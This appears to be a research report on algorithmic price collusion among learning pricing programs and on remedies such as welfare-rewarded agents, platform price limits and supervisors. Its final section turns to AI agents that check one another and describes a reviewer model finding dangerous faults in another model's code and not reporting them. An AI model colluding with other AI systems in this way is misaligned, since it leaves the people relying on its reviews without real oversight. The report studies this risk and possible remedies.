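RenewEconomy reports that the AEMC also hopes home batteries will make collusion less profitable by selling more electricity whenever prices rise. Whether they do depends on who controls them. Fifteen companies were already selling automated bidding software in Australia's electricity market in 2021. If a few such companies also ran most of the home batteries, the market would resemble the one in which Abada and Lambin first found what seemed to be collusion.

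## Does the way agents learn matter more than who trains them?

The same two sellers in the same market can end up with prices near the monopoly level or near the competitive level, depending on how their pricing programs learn. Programs that learn only about the prices they charge can get stuck at high prices without punishing each other. If they also work out what other prices would have earned, they usually compete. Better learning offers less protection against high prices when programs remember past prices and value future profits, because keeping prices high and retaliating against price cuts can then be their best choice.

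### Retaliation or faulty learning

Calvano and colleagues think that the threat of retaliation kept their Q-learning programs' prices high. In the setting they studied most closely, both programs were playing a best response to each other in about half of the sessions. On average, a program could have raised its discounted profit by only 0.2 percent by switching to its best response. The profit gain also fell as the programs put less weight on future profit, from over 0.8 to 0.16 at a discount factor of 0.35. At lower discount factors it rose slightly, which retaliation cannot explain. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a low discount factor also speeds up the programs' updating, which can disrupt learning.

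Other researchers think faulty learning explains much more. Abada and Lambin suggest that their simulated battery operators explored too little. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, point to programs that update only their estimate for the action they took. Banchio and Mantegazza, in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, show how the estimates of two such programs can become linked, so that both return to a high price together. These explanations overlap, because a program that rarely tries a price and learns about it only by trying it will have an outdated estimate of what that price earns.

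Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, challenges Calvano and colleagues' result. Programs form their first estimates while their rivals are still experimenting, and the errors in those estimates persist when all the programs reduce their experimentation together. Lambin argues that this produces both the high prices and the apparent punishments, and that the punishments do not cause the high prices. As evidence, Lambin reports that prices stay above the competitive level in the same market when the programs have no memory. Calvano and colleagues had found that most of the profit gain disappears in that case. Lambin's extended abstract does not give the price levels, so the two findings may conflict less than they seem to.

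### A price war, update by update

Banchio and Mantegazza use a market with two sellers and two possible prices, 0.5 and 2. Production costs nothing, total sales equal 3 minus the lowest price, and sellers that charge the same price split the sales. If both charge 2, each earns 1. If both charge 0.5, each earns 0.625. If only one charges 0.5, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each seller earns more by charging 0.5 whatever its rival does, but both earn more if they both charge 2 than if they both charge 0.5.

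Suppose each seller's program has no memory of past prices and cares only about the current round. It keeps one estimate for each price and charges the price with the higher estimate. After each round it updates only the price it charged:

new estimate = 0.8 × old estimate + 0.2 × profit

Both programs start with an estimate of 1.000 for 2 and 0.950 for 0.5. In round 1, A tries 0.5 as an experiment. The table shows what follows and each program's estimates after each round.

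| Round | A's price | B's price | A's estimate for 2 | A's estimate for 0.5 | B's estimate for 2 | B's estimate for 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.000 | 1.010 | 0.800 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.800 | 0.885 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.933 | 0.800 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.871 | 0.800 | 0.891 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.822 | 0.800 | 0.838 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.783 | 0.800 | 0.795 |
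| 7 | 2 | 2 | 0.840 | 0.783 | 0.840 | 0.795 |

A's experiment earns 1.25, so A is set to charge 0.5 again. B earns nothing and switches to 0.5 as well. In round 3, A returns to 2 before B does and earns nothing. Both programs' estimates for 2 are now 0.800 and do not change while neither charges 2. Their estimates for 0.5 fall together because both keep earning 0.625. In round 7, both estimates for 0.5 are below 0.800, so both programs return to 2 at the same time and each earns 1.

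Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The programs learn independently, but their estimates move together because each one's profit depends on both prices. An outsider would see a high price, an undercut, a price war and a return to the high price, although neither program can remember an undercut or intend to punish one. Banchio and Mantegazza think this should count as collusion because it happens systematically and keeps prices high, while this report classes it as seeming collusion.

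The outcome changes if the programs also update their estimate for the price they did not charge, using what it would have earned against the rival's actual price. After round 2, A then values a price of 2 at 0.800 and a price of 0.5 at 0.933, while B values them at 0.640 and 0.833. Each further round at 0.5 cuts the estimate for 2 by a fifth, but the estimate for 0.5 never falls below 0.625, so neither program goes back to 2. In simulations by Asker and colleagues, where programs gave no weight to future profits, updating the estimates for every price also led to competitive prices, while updating only the estimate for the price charged could lead to prices close to the monopoly level.

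Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that, when each player in a game has an action that is best whatever the others do, a program that updates all its estimates at the same speed learns to play that action. This holds for any number of opponents using any algorithms, provided that every combination of the opponents' actions keeps occurring.

To update every price, a program needs information about what the other prices would have earned. A marketplace could supply it, as Google does when it tells bidders in its display advertising auctions the minimum bid that would have won. Publishing every bid might make it easier for bidders to collude, so Banchio and Mantegazza recommend giving each bidder only what it needs to evaluate its own alternatives. A program can also manage without this information by giving more weight to what it learns from rare choices. If it charges a price in 5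 percent of rounds, each of those rounds counts twenty times as much.

### How much exploration is enough

More frequent experiments also help, because they stop estimates from becoming outdated. Banchio and Mantegazza calculate how much exploration their programs need in another prisoner's dilemma. Two players each have two dollars and decide whether to put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally even if only one of them paid in. Keeping the money is always better for the individual. In a simplified version where both programs start with the same estimates, cooperation can persist only if the share of rounds in which they explore is below

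1 − √((2 − g) / g)

This is about 10 percent when g is 1.1, 42 percent when it is 1.5 and 67 percent when it is 1.8. Programs in such experiments usually explore in 10 percent of rounds or less, so they can keep cooperating unless the benefit of cooperation is small.

Coupling also occurred in a more complicated setting. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers that chose which of three search keywords to bid on, with eight possible combinations and values that changed at random. Bidding on all three was always best for the individual advertiser. In 18 of 50 runs, though, each learned not to bid on the other's brand name, which doubled their expected profits.

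In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) show that Q-learning programs without memory may never learn to compete in a prisoner's dilemma if their exploration fades too quickly. Once a program overestimates the payoff from cooperating relative to competing, it needs to experiment to correct the error. They also find that programs do not settle on cooperation if exploration continues at a constant rate forever. Banchio and Mantegazza's programs, which explored at a constant rate of 10 percent, did cooperate, but they kept switching between cooperation and competition.

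Abada and colleagues then tested programs with a one-round memory in a Cournot market. The programs still explored in 0.1, 1 or 10 percent of rounds at the end of training, and those that explored more cooperated less.

### The reply from Calvano and colleagues

*Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (Calvano and colleagues, 2023) accepts that some high prices come from faulty learning, but argues that this depends on how the programs explore. It compares random exploration, in which programs choose random prices less and less often, as in the original experiment, with optimistic initialisation. Under optimistic initialisation, programs make no random choices, but they start by overestimating what every price will earn, so when one earns less than estimated, they try another. They stop searching once a price earns as much as its estimate, even if a price they tried earlier would now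 earn more.

Two sellers offered the same product, which cost 1 to make and which customers would buy at any price up to 2. The table summarises 1,000 simulations for each setting.

| Programs | Random exploration | Optimistic initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost | well above cost |
| One-round memory, very impatient | competitive | high |
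| One-round memory, patient | high, with over 80% of monopoly profit | high |

Under random exploration, prices rose only when the programs could remember an undercut and gave weight to future profits, the conditions under which collusion is possible in theory. Patient programs also punished forced price cuts. Under optimistic initialisation, programs with no memory or no patience still charged high prices, without any punishment. This difference may explain why Luo and colleagues, whose trained programs started with optimistic estimates, found high profits but no sign of credible threats.

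The reply makes it harder to dismiss all algorithmic collusion as a mistake, but it does not settle why the programs punish each other. Epivent and Lambin found that the programs in the original experiment also punish a rival for raising its price. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, consider this inconsistent with any rational collusive strategy and think it more likely reflects unstable learning. Calvano and colleagues answer that a grim trigger also punishes price rises, but they too find the behaviour puzzling in programs that learn by trial and error.

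Pai and colleagues find credible punishment only in simple Q-learning programs with a short memory. In most experiments with neural networks, the programs responded weakly or briefly to forced price cuts, or researchers did not test how they responded. Frick's soft actor-critic programs are a partial exception.

### When a better program meets a simple one

If high prices come from a mistake, a better program should be able to profit from it. Abada and colleagues tested this by matching Q-learning against an actor-critic algorithm, a relative of the one Frick used. The actor-critic programs consistently earned more than the Q-learning programs they faced, and the seeming collusion disappeared when the more sophisticated programs competed with one another. Two simpler methods that adjust the probability of each action without first estimating its value gave similar results.

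A manager who expects a rival to use Q-learning would therefore do better with the actor-critic program. If both managers reason this way, the market becomes competitive. Abada and colleagues conclude that choosing an overly simple program might be a sign of tacit collusion. Carissimo and colleagues similarly regard certain settings as evidence of coordination.

Sophistication does not always have this effect. Calvano and colleagues cite Frick's work as evidence that actor-critic programs can learn genuine collusion much faster than Q-learning. Frick's sellers set prices for differentiated products, while Abada and colleagues' sellers chose quantities, so the market may matter as much as the algorithm. A smarter program can exploit a rival's mistakes, but has less to exploit when the rival retaliates effectively.

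### Algorithms that minimise regret

Computer scientists often judge a learning algorithm by its regret. External regret is the difference between what the algorithm earned and what the best fixed action would have earned over the same rounds. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero.

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, tested two standard algorithms of this kind in the market of Calvano and colleagues, and prices settled at the competitive level. But they also prove that having no external regret does not guarantee competitive prices. Their proof uses a market where customers always buy from one of two sellers and the competitive price is 2. Suppose both sellers charge 10 in 99 percent of rounds and 1,000 in the other 1 percent, always at the same time. Each earns an average of about 9.9 a round. A seller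 that switched to a fixed price just low enough to undercut 10 would earn about 7.1, because it would miss the rare large profits. If it instead undercut only 1,000, it would earn about 9.8, because it would sell almost nothing in ordinary rounds. No fixed price does better than the current pattern, so neither seller has any external regret.

The proof shows that such algorithms exist, but not that firms are likely to use them. It also assumes that customers will pay any price, which real customers will not.

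### Programs that stop playing inferior actions

Nisan and Zerah then define a class of algorithms for which they can rule out such outcomes. One action empirically dominates another, at a tolerance d, if after t rounds

number of rounds in which the other action would have earned at least as much ≤ d × t

With a tolerance of 1 percent, a price of 0.5 dominates a price of 2 after 1,000 rounds if 2 would have earned at least as much as 0.5 in at most ten of those rounds. A program is domination-avoiding if it eventually almost stops playing dominated actions, whatever its opponents do. More exactly, for any error rate above zero, there must be some tolerance above zero at which the share of rounds where the program plays dominated actions is, in the long run, no higher than the error rate.

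Their main theorem covers any finite game with any number of players, if they all use domination-avoiding programs. It concerns the actions removed by repeatedly deleting every action that some other action beats against all the opponents' remaining choices. The share of rounds in which players choose one of these deleted actions falls to zero.

How much this rules out depends on the game. In the Cournot market used earlier, a seller never gains by making more than 60 units, its best reply to a rival that makes nothing. If neither of the two sellers makes more than 60, neither gains by making fewer than 30. If both make at least 30, neither gains by making more than 45. The range keeps narrowing until only the competitive quantity of 40 remains.

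With three sellers, the deletion stops after the first step. A seller's two rivals could still make anything from 0 to 120 units between them, so any quantity from 0 to 60 could be its best reply. The collusive quantity of 20 each survives, so the theorem does not rule out collusion here. Although the theorem covers any number of players, it can rule out collusion between two sellers and then fail to do so when a third enters.

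For price competition, Nisan and Zerah prove the competitive result for two identical sellers with the kind of demand that Calvano and colleagues used. In the long run, nearly all the prices sellers charge are within two steps of the competitive price on the list of available prices. With 15 prices about 0.04 apart and a competitive price of 1.47, two steps is about 0.08. The theorem does not give the number of rounds this takes.

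Many standard algorithms are domination-avoiding, including fictitious play, which chooses the best response to the opponents' past behaviour, and multiplicative weights, which makes an action more likely the more it would have earned. Algorithms with no internal regret are also domination-avoiding. They could not have gained by replacing one action with another every time they played it, which is a stricter condition than having no external regret.

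All of these programs remain in the class when given a limited memory. Nisan and Zerah therefore think Q-learning can collude because it takes future profits into account. Such a program may keep charging 2, even though 0.5 would earn more this round, because it predicts that cutting its price would start a price war. In the two-price example above, however, the programs returned to 2 while ignoring future profits, although 0.5 would have earned more in every round. A short-sighted program is therefore not necessarily domination-avoiding. Nisan and Zerah also expect sufficiently clever agents to fall outside the class and be able to collude.

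### High prices when one seller does not retaliate

The theorem also requires every seller to use a domination-avoiding program. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) study a case where only one does. The first seller commits to any no-regret algorithm, and the second then looks for the most profitable way to price against it. Prices end up within a constant factor of the monopoly price, and both sellers share the profit, even if the second never reacts to the first.

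Suppose production costs nothing and customers buy from the cheaper of two sellers at any price up to 1. The second seller draws its price at random between 0.37 and 1, because if it always charged 1, the first would undercut it and take every sale. The chance that the second seller charges at least p is 0.37 / p, so any fixed price p in this range earns the first seller the same average amount, p × 0.37 / p = 0.37. A tiny change in the probabilities makes a price just below 1 the most profitable, so the first seller learns to charge that. The second seller is then cheaper in 63 percent of rounds and also earns about 0.37 on average. Customers pay about 0.74 on average, which matches the share of the monopoly price that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues estimate numerically.

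Neither seller threatens the other, and the first is not failing to optimise, since no fixed price would earn it more. If the first seller's algorithm has no swap regret, a close relative of internal regret, there is a pair of strategies like this from which neither seller could gain by switching. Nisan and Zerah classify such algorithms as domination-avoiding, so one domination-avoiding seller is not enough to keep a two-seller market competitive.

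This matters for regulation because some researchers have proposed treating algorithms without swap regret as competitive. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues note that such algorithms guarantee competitive prices only if both sellers use one. They also prove that prices become competitive if both sellers use common no-regret algorithms that avoid actions with a poor average record.

### What changes when learners multiply

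Splitting control among more learners should weaken collusion based on reward and punishment, because each learner gets a smaller share of the profit and it becomes harder to identify who cheated. But four Q-learning programs still punished price cuts, so adding a few learners may not be enough to prevent such collusion.

Adding sellers need not weaken coupling unless the learners keep exploring. Suppose the two-price market has four sellers, with starting estimates halved to match their smaller shares of the profit. After one seller tries a price of 0.5, all four return to 2 in round 5, two rounds sooner than the two sellers did. The three undercut sellers have identical experiences, so their estimates move together.

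Continued exploration would eventually break this up. If each seller tries 0.5 in one round out of a hundred, some seller undercuts the rest in almost every round of a market with 1,000 sellers. With 48 or more sellers, one that charges 2 earns less on average than it would if everyone charged 0.5. But in most pricing experiments exploration fades to almost nothing, and a large number of sellers would then no longer break this up.

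Mistakes from too little exploration may become more common as the number of learners grows, because each household's program has less data than a company's. If so, the improvement in Abada and Lambin's battery market may be due more to the number of competitors than to separate learning.

A different update rule could prevent coupling even in a market with only two sellers, where splitting control may not be practical, but it would not stop far-sighted programs from colluding deliberately. According to Calvano and colleagues, Asker and colleagues' programs that updated every price still learned genuine collusion when the market made it possible.

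One seller can sustain high prices against a no-regret rival, but probably not against several, because two sellers using common no-regret algorithms would undercut each other whatever a third one charged. This remains a conjecture, since Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove their results only for two sellers.

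## Can an agent rewarded for social welfare break up collusion?

An agent rewarded for social welfare can lower prices in a colluding market, but it may need about half of all sales to bring them down to the competitive level. In Abada and Lambin's simulated battery market, adding such an agent did not stop the seeming collusion, but a regulated company did reduce it by taking part while the other programs were learning. In simulations, platforms have had better results by setting rules for sellers instead of competing with them, but those rules can fail when costs change.

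A welfare-rewarded agent trades in the market like any other participant, but its reward is total welfare, which is the buyers' gain from trading plus all the sellers' profits. In other versions, the reward is the buyers' gain alone or a reduction in the rivals' excess profits.

### How much the agent has to produce

In the Cournot market used earlier, each unit costs 10 and the price is 130 minus total output. Total welfare is highest when sellers make 120 units in total and the price equals cost. An agent rewarded for total welfare therefore makes the difference between 120 units and its rivals' output, if it has enough capacity. If two rivals collude and make 30 units each, the agent makes 60, the price falls to 10 and nobody earns a profit.

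An agent with less capacity produces as much as it can, and its rivals adjust. If it produces K units, two colluding rivals do best by producing (120 − K)/2 units between them, while two competing rivals produce (120 − K)/3 units each.

| Agent's output | Price if rivals collude | Agent's share of sales if rivals collude | Price if rivals compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0% | 50 |
| 20 | 60 | 29% | 43 |
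| 40 | 50 | 50% | 37 |
| 60 | 40 | 67% | 30 |
| 120 | 10 | 100% | 10 |

Colluding rivals cut their output by one unit for every two the agent adds. The agent must supply half the market to bring the price down to 50, the price two competing sellers would charge without the agent.

The agent also doesn't make collusion harder to sustain. Its rivals face a smaller market of the same shape, and the critical discount factor for two Cournot sellers is 0.53 whatever the market's size. Customers pay less because total supply is higher, but the rivals have as much reason as before to restrict their own output.

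Rewarding the agent for reducing excess profits could work even less well. Without the agent, each rival earns 1,800 by colluding and 1,600 by competing. If the agent makes 7 units, the colluding rivals' profits fall to about 1,600 each, but the price is still about 67. An agent rewarded only for reducing profits above 1,600 would then have no reason to produce more.

### Public firms and mavericks

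Economists have studied a similar arrangement in mixed markets, where a state-owned firm that maximises welfare competes with private firms. De Fraja and Delbono showed in 1989 that, with enough private rivals, total welfare can be higher if the state-owned firm maximises profit instead.

This can happen when unit costs rise with output. Suppose that in the same market, each firm's last unit costs 10 plus the number of units the firm makes. Three private firms compete with a fourth firm that maximises either profit or welfare.

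| Three private firms | Fourth firm | Price | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| compete | competes for profit | 50.0 | 5,600 |
| compete | maximises welfare | 44.3 | 5,584 |
| collude | joins the collusion | 76.7 | 4,622 |
| collude | maximises welfare | 53.6 | 5,117 |

When the private firms compete, the welfare-maximising firm expands until its last unit costs 44, although a rival could make one more unit for about 27. Customers pay less, but dividing production this way wastes slightly more than they gain. With only one or two private rivals, the welfare-maximising firm would still raise total welfare. When the private firms collude, it raises total welfare by about 11 percent. In this example, adding the welfare-maximising firm would therefore do little harm if a regulator wrongly suspected collusion, and much more good if the suspicion were correct.

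Another precedent is the maverick, which is what competition authorities call a firm that tends to undercut its rivals or otherwise disrupt their coordination. Authorities are wary of mergers that would remove one. A maverick needs no subsidy because it profits from cutting prices, whereas a welfare-rewarded agent may have to sell at a price that does not cover all its costs.

Experiments described earlier suggest that a maverick's influence depends on its size and its rivals' behaviour. In Dufwenberg and Gneezy's experiment, one student always bid the minimum but did not bring down the others' bids, and Hettich's learning programs colluded around a seller with a predictable rule. But prices fell when Deshpande and Jacobson let programs that maximised current profit run the largest firms, and when Keppo and colleagues paired a patient agent with a short-sighted one. None of these experiments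 rewarded an agent for welfare, which might have a stronger or weaker effect.

### The agent in the battery market

Abada and Lambin tested the proposal by adding a player to their market of competing battery fleets whose goal was to maximise social surplus or minimise the other companies' excess profits. To their surprise, this player did not significantly reduce the seeming collusion.

The learning regulator may have made welfare worse. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in the 2020 version of the study, welfare was lower with the regulator than under the collusive outcome. A welfare-rewarded agent can reduce welfare if it trades at the wrong times while it is still learning, or if its rivals hold back more electricity than it adds.

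It may also have had trouble learning what to do. Total welfare depends on every company's decisions, so the reward of an agent with a small fleet would vary mostly for reasons unrelated to its own trades. Its rivals would also still be changing their behaviour while it learned.

The second intervention gave a regulated company, such as the operator of the transmission grid, a disciplining role while the other programs were learning. Abada and Lambin report that this moved the market substantially towards the outcome with the highest welfare, and describe it as teaching the trading programs to avoid collusion.

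Their conference summary gives no figures for either intervention and does not report how much the regulated company traded or whether prices stayed low after it stopped. The contrast between the two results is therefore a good reason to study timing, but weak evidence that a temporary intervention would work in a real electricity market.

### Why early intervention might last

Programs carry what they learned during training into later rounds, so a temporary agent can have a lasting effect if it changes their estimates enough. This can happen in the two-price market from the previous section, where two programs without memory choose between prices of 0.5 and 2, and each updates its estimate only for the price it charged. An agent that always charges 0.5 then joins them.

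In that case, a program that charges 2 sells nothing. If all three sellers charge 0.5, each earns about 0.417. Both programs start with estimates of 1.000 for a price of 2 and 0.950 for a price of 0.5, so they make the same choices.

| Round | Programs' price | Estimate for 2 | Estimate for 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.800 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.843 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.758 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
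| 5 | 0.5 | 0.640 | 0.690 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.640 | 0.635 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.512 | 0.635 |

If the agent leaves after round 6, both programs charge 2 in the next round. Each earns 1, and high prices return at once. If it leaves one round later, after round 7, both charge 0.5 and earn 0.625. This is more than the 0.512 they estimate for a price of 2, so they keep charging 0.5 unless both happen to experiment with 2 at the same time more than once.

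An agent that arrives after the programs have stopped learning cannot change their estimates. It can serve customers at a low price, but once it leaves, the programs will charge 2 as before. So whether the programs are still learning matters more than how long they have been in the market.

Programs that remember past prices may be harder to influence. While the agent keeps prices low, these programs learn mostly about situations with low prices. If they had already learned to collude, their estimates for situations with high prices could remain unchanged and lead them to collude again later. An agent present from the beginning could prevent them from forming those estimates.

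Trained programs can return to high prices quickly after a short disruption. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) simulates sellers with a limited stock and a deadline, such as airlines selling seats. Two kinds of neural-network program competed briefly, then learned to collude. When the experimenters forced a program to deviate from the collusive price, the programs soon returned to it. The intervention proposed for the battery market is much longer than a forced deviation, so it could still have a lasting effect.

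The cause of the high prices also matters. If it is imperfect exploration, as *Artificial Intelligence* suggests, an agent introduced early could correct a mistake that the programs would not correct themselves. If the programs instead keep prices high because undercutting would trigger retaliation, they would have a reason to resume colluding once the agent left.

### A platform that learns which sellers to show

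An online marketplace can influence prices without selling anything, because it decides which offers customers see. Amazon's "buy box", for example, promotes particular offers on a product's page. Brero and colleagues trained a program to set a price limit for such a box, and customers could buy only from sellers who charged no more than the limit.

The platform's reward was consumer surplus, the buyers' gain from trading. Training repeated the following cycle:

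1. The platform chose a rule that set the limit, either as a fixed number or based on the sellers' current prices.
2. Two Q-learning sellers started learning afresh and adapted to the rule for 50,000 rounds. The platform received no reward during this time.
3. The sellers stopped learning and exploring for 30 rounds, and the platform received the consumer surplus from each round as its reward.
4. The platform adjusted its rule, and the cycle began again.

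The full training of 50 million rounds allowed about 1,000 cycles. By the end, the platform showed both sellers, and both charged the lowest price that covered their costs. This happened in all ten runs, with either kind of rule.

The table puts the result in context, using the market's demand formula. Each seller's unit cost was 1.

| What customers see | Price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
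| Both sellers at the monopoly price | 1.92 | 0.33 |
| Both sellers at the competitive price | 1.47 | 0.72 |
| One seller at the lowest price above cost | 1.24 | 0.77 |
| Both sellers at the lowest price above cost | 1.24 | 0.94 |

The learned rule brought prices well below the competitive benchmark and cut each seller's profit to about half its competitive level, so it removed ordinary market power as well as any collusion. Customers in this simulation benefited, but the result tests a learned price limit as much as a way to break up collusion.

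Brero and colleagues compared their learned rules with two that Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest had designed by hand. One shows only the cheapest seller, and the other also takes past prices into account. Both raised consumer surplus, the second more than the first, but they left customers with only one seller to buy from. The learned rules did considerably better than either.

The platform's success depended on how it learned. When it learned alongside the sellers and received a reward in every round, it did no better than the best hand-made rule. A new rule may look bad at first because sellers need time to adapt to it. Keeping each rule fixed for 50,000 rounds let the platform evaluate it by the prices that followed. Abada and Lambin's added player may have failed partly because it could not evaluate its actions this way, although it also could not hide expensive sellers.

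The platform learned equally well without access to the sellers' software, when it saw only their prices and the sellers kept learning during the reward rounds. It also succeeded with a simpler reward that counted the sellers on display and subtracted their prices, so an exact measure of consumer surplus may not be necessary.

Changing costs caused more trouble. With a fixed limit suited to a unit cost of 1, consumer surplus fell to zero when costs rose to 1.38 or 1.67. Brero and colleagues therefore trained another version in which sellers quoted random prices in 40 percent of the reward rounds. The rules that responded to current prices then worked much better at higher costs and still reduced collusion considerably when costs were 1.

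Such a rule lets sellers charge more when their costs rise, but it has no direct information about those costs. Sellers might learn to charge high prices together so that the rule treats them as high-cost firms. The experiment had only two sellers and five prices, to keep computing time down, so it is a limited test of this danger.

### A supervisor that penalises predictable prices

Schlechtinger (2024), in *Investigating, Predicting, and Mitigating Collusive Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Pricing AIs*, tested a supervisor that tried to detect collusion from prices. In earlier simulations, colluding programs had moved their prices in regular patterns, so the supervisor used simple machine-learning methods to predict upcoming prices from recent ones and treated accurate predictions as a sign of collusion.

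In the first tests, the supervisor changed the programs' prices directly. Depending on the version, it reversed a price change, replaced it with a random one or repeated the previous one. None of these versions stopped the high prices or the regular patterns, even when the supervisor waited for five collusive rounds in a row before acting.

The next approach reduced the programs' rewards whenever their prices were predictable. Depending on how the supervisor measured predictability, the programs either behaved much as before or set prices almost at random. According to Schlechtinger, continuous penalties at best lower the profit that the programs try to reach together.

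Rare but very large penalties had more effect. A program lost 10,000 points of reward after 5 or 100 collusive rounds, depending on the version. The regular patterns disappeared, but prices stayed above the competitive level. They fell only when Schlechtinger also changed the market so that customers always bought the cheapest product.

That change makes it harder to tell how much the penalties contributed. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) studies the same kind of market without a supervisor. Prices exceeded the competitive level in every run, although programs had trouble earning high profits when customers bought only the cheapest product. The supervisor therefore probably helped lower prices, but tougher competition may explain part of the improvement.

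Predictability is also a poor measure of welfare. The supervisor would penalise two sellers that charged the competitive price every day, because they would be perfectly predictable, while sellers that switched at random between high prices could avoid the penalty. This may be why the penalties disrupted the patterns without lowering prices in the first market.

The approach also depends on the firms' cooperation. Schlechtinger assumes that every firm feeds the supervisor's penalty into its own program in the same way. A competition authority can fine a company, but the fine will not change how the company's program learns unless someone includes it in the program's reward.

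### A market designer that sets a price cap

Renshaw-Whitman, Zobernig and colleagues (2024), in *Non-stationarity in multiagent reinforcement learning in electricity market simulation*, treated the market designer as another learning agent. The designer set a maximum electricity price while one, three or five firms learned how much to produce. Its reward was a weighted sum of the gains to consumers and producers.

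Electricity cost $40 per megawatt-hour to produce. Without a cap, the competitive price in this market would be $270 with one firm, $155 with three and $117 with five. The final price was high when the designer's reward gave all the weight to producers, and it fell towards $40 as the weight on consumers increased. Results varied substantially between settings, and Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues suggest that letting the firms see the cap might make learning more stable.

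Each market in this experiment lasted a single round, and the firms had no record of earlier rounds, so they could not punish each other for producing more. The experiment shows that a designer rewarded for social welfare can learn to limit ordinary market power, but it provides little evidence about tacit collusion.

A designer or platform has an important advantage over an agent that only trades, because it can apply one price limit to every seller, while the agent has to supply enough of the product to force prices down. But the designer's mistakes also affect everyone. A cap below the sellers' costs can stop all production, whereas a trading agent that sets its price too low first loses money itself.

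### Losses, exits and exploitation

An agent that drives the price down to cost earns nothing towards fixed expenses such as batteries, staff and software. Someone else has to pay for these, and taxpayers or electricity customers may object if the benefits are hard to measure.

Private firms have fixed expenses too, and the agent may drive some of them out. Suppose each of two private firms in the first Cournot market pays 1,000 a round to stay open. If they compete without the agent, each earns 1,600 before this expense and the price is 50. If the agent makes 30 units, the price falls to 40, but each firm earns only 900 before the expense, so one leaves. The remaining firm makes 45 units and the price rises to 55, which is more than customers paid before the agent arrived. A potential competitor could decide not to enter for the same reason.

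Rivals can also take advantage of an agent's predictable behaviour. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) discusses "adversarial collusion", in which one firm exploits regularities in its competitors' pricing programs and raises every firm's profits. Rivals could easily study a welfare-rewarded agent with a fixed rule to find such regularities.

A short-sighted agent with limited energy can leave colluding rivals with more profit. Suppose the agent runs a battery that can sell 60 units over two hours, and the first Cournot market describes demand in each hour. If it sells 30 units an hour, two colluding rivals earn a combined 4,050 over the two hours. A short-sighted agent would sell all 60 in the first hour, because each sale raises welfare immediately. The rivals could then charge the full monopoly price in the second hour, which would raise their combined profit to 4,500. The agent needs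 to plan ahead and keep rivals from learning when its battery is empty.

The agent's owners must also decide whose gains count. The results of Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues depended heavily on the weight given to consumers. Total welfare is a natural choice for a regulator, but it counts a dollar of profit the same as a dollar saved by a household, so lower prices raise it only when they lead to more trade or cheaper production.

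### When firms retrain their programs

The agent can influence what the programs learn only if it is present while they learn. If firms train their programs in private simulations, the programs might learn to collude before they encounter the agent. A regulator could require firms to include a copy of the agent in their simulations, but it would then have to check that they did.

Learning in the market can also take years with algorithms as slow as those of Calvano and colleagues. Faster algorithms would shorten this, but firms may replace or retrain their programs at different times. The regulated company might therefore have to stay in the market almost permanently, and would have to cover its costs like any other public firm.

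A platform's rule can stay in force while sellers change their software. Brero and colleagues' training method also worked when sellers restarted their learning at different times. The rule would still need updating if costs or products changed. A platform that earns a commission on every sale might also prefer higher prices than are best for its customers.

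## Do these findings carry over to AI agents that are not setting prices?

There is little direct evidence on whether larger groups of AI agents collude less outside markets. The reasons to expect larger groups to collude less apply only if the agents decide independently, if each would gain by defecting, and if the collusion fails once a few refuse to join. Copies of one model working together may meet none of these conditions.

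Developers increasingly use AI systems to check other AI systems. Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and point out that many AI safety methods rely on the systems not cooperating. For example, one model might write a program while another reviews it for dangerous faults. If the reviewer finds faults but does not report them, its approval is worthless, and the people relying on it may be worse off than with no reviewer.

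### Few tested remedies, nearly all in markets

In an early 2025 review, Hammond and colleagues found even fewer studies on preventing AI collusion than on detecting it. The exceptions they list are the learned display rule of Brero and colleagues, the decentralised learning and early intervention of Abada and Lambin, and a 2022 study by Cartea and colleagues, which found that a larger minimum step between prices can obstruct collusion. Hammond and colleagues note that this research covers only "a narrow range of purely economic settings" and call for more general methods.

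Decentralised learning has no obvious counterpart among agents that check one another. Splitting a battery fleet creates sellers with separate profits, but replacing one reviewer with ten does not make the reviewers rivals unless each gains from catching what the others miss.

Other remedies may be easier to apply within one company than in a market. Hammond and colleagues warn that changing agents' objectives is unlikely to help when self-interested firms build the agents independently. A company that runs its own group of agents doesn't have this problem, because it can choose how it trains each agent, what the agent sees and which others it can talk to.

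### Remedies as changes to a game

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) takes a more general approach by defining collusion for partially observable stochastic games. In each round of such a game, every agent sees part of the situation and chooses an action, and the actions together affect each agent's reward and what happens next. A repeated market fits this description, and so does a team of agents writing software.

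A remedy changes some part of the game, such as the agents' actions, observations or rewards. The table groups some market remedies by the part they change and adds possible counterparts for agents that review work.

| What changes | In a market | Among reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | a price cap or larger price steps | each reviewer must answer a fixed list of questions |
| Observations | less data on individual competitors | reviewers do not see one another's verdicts |
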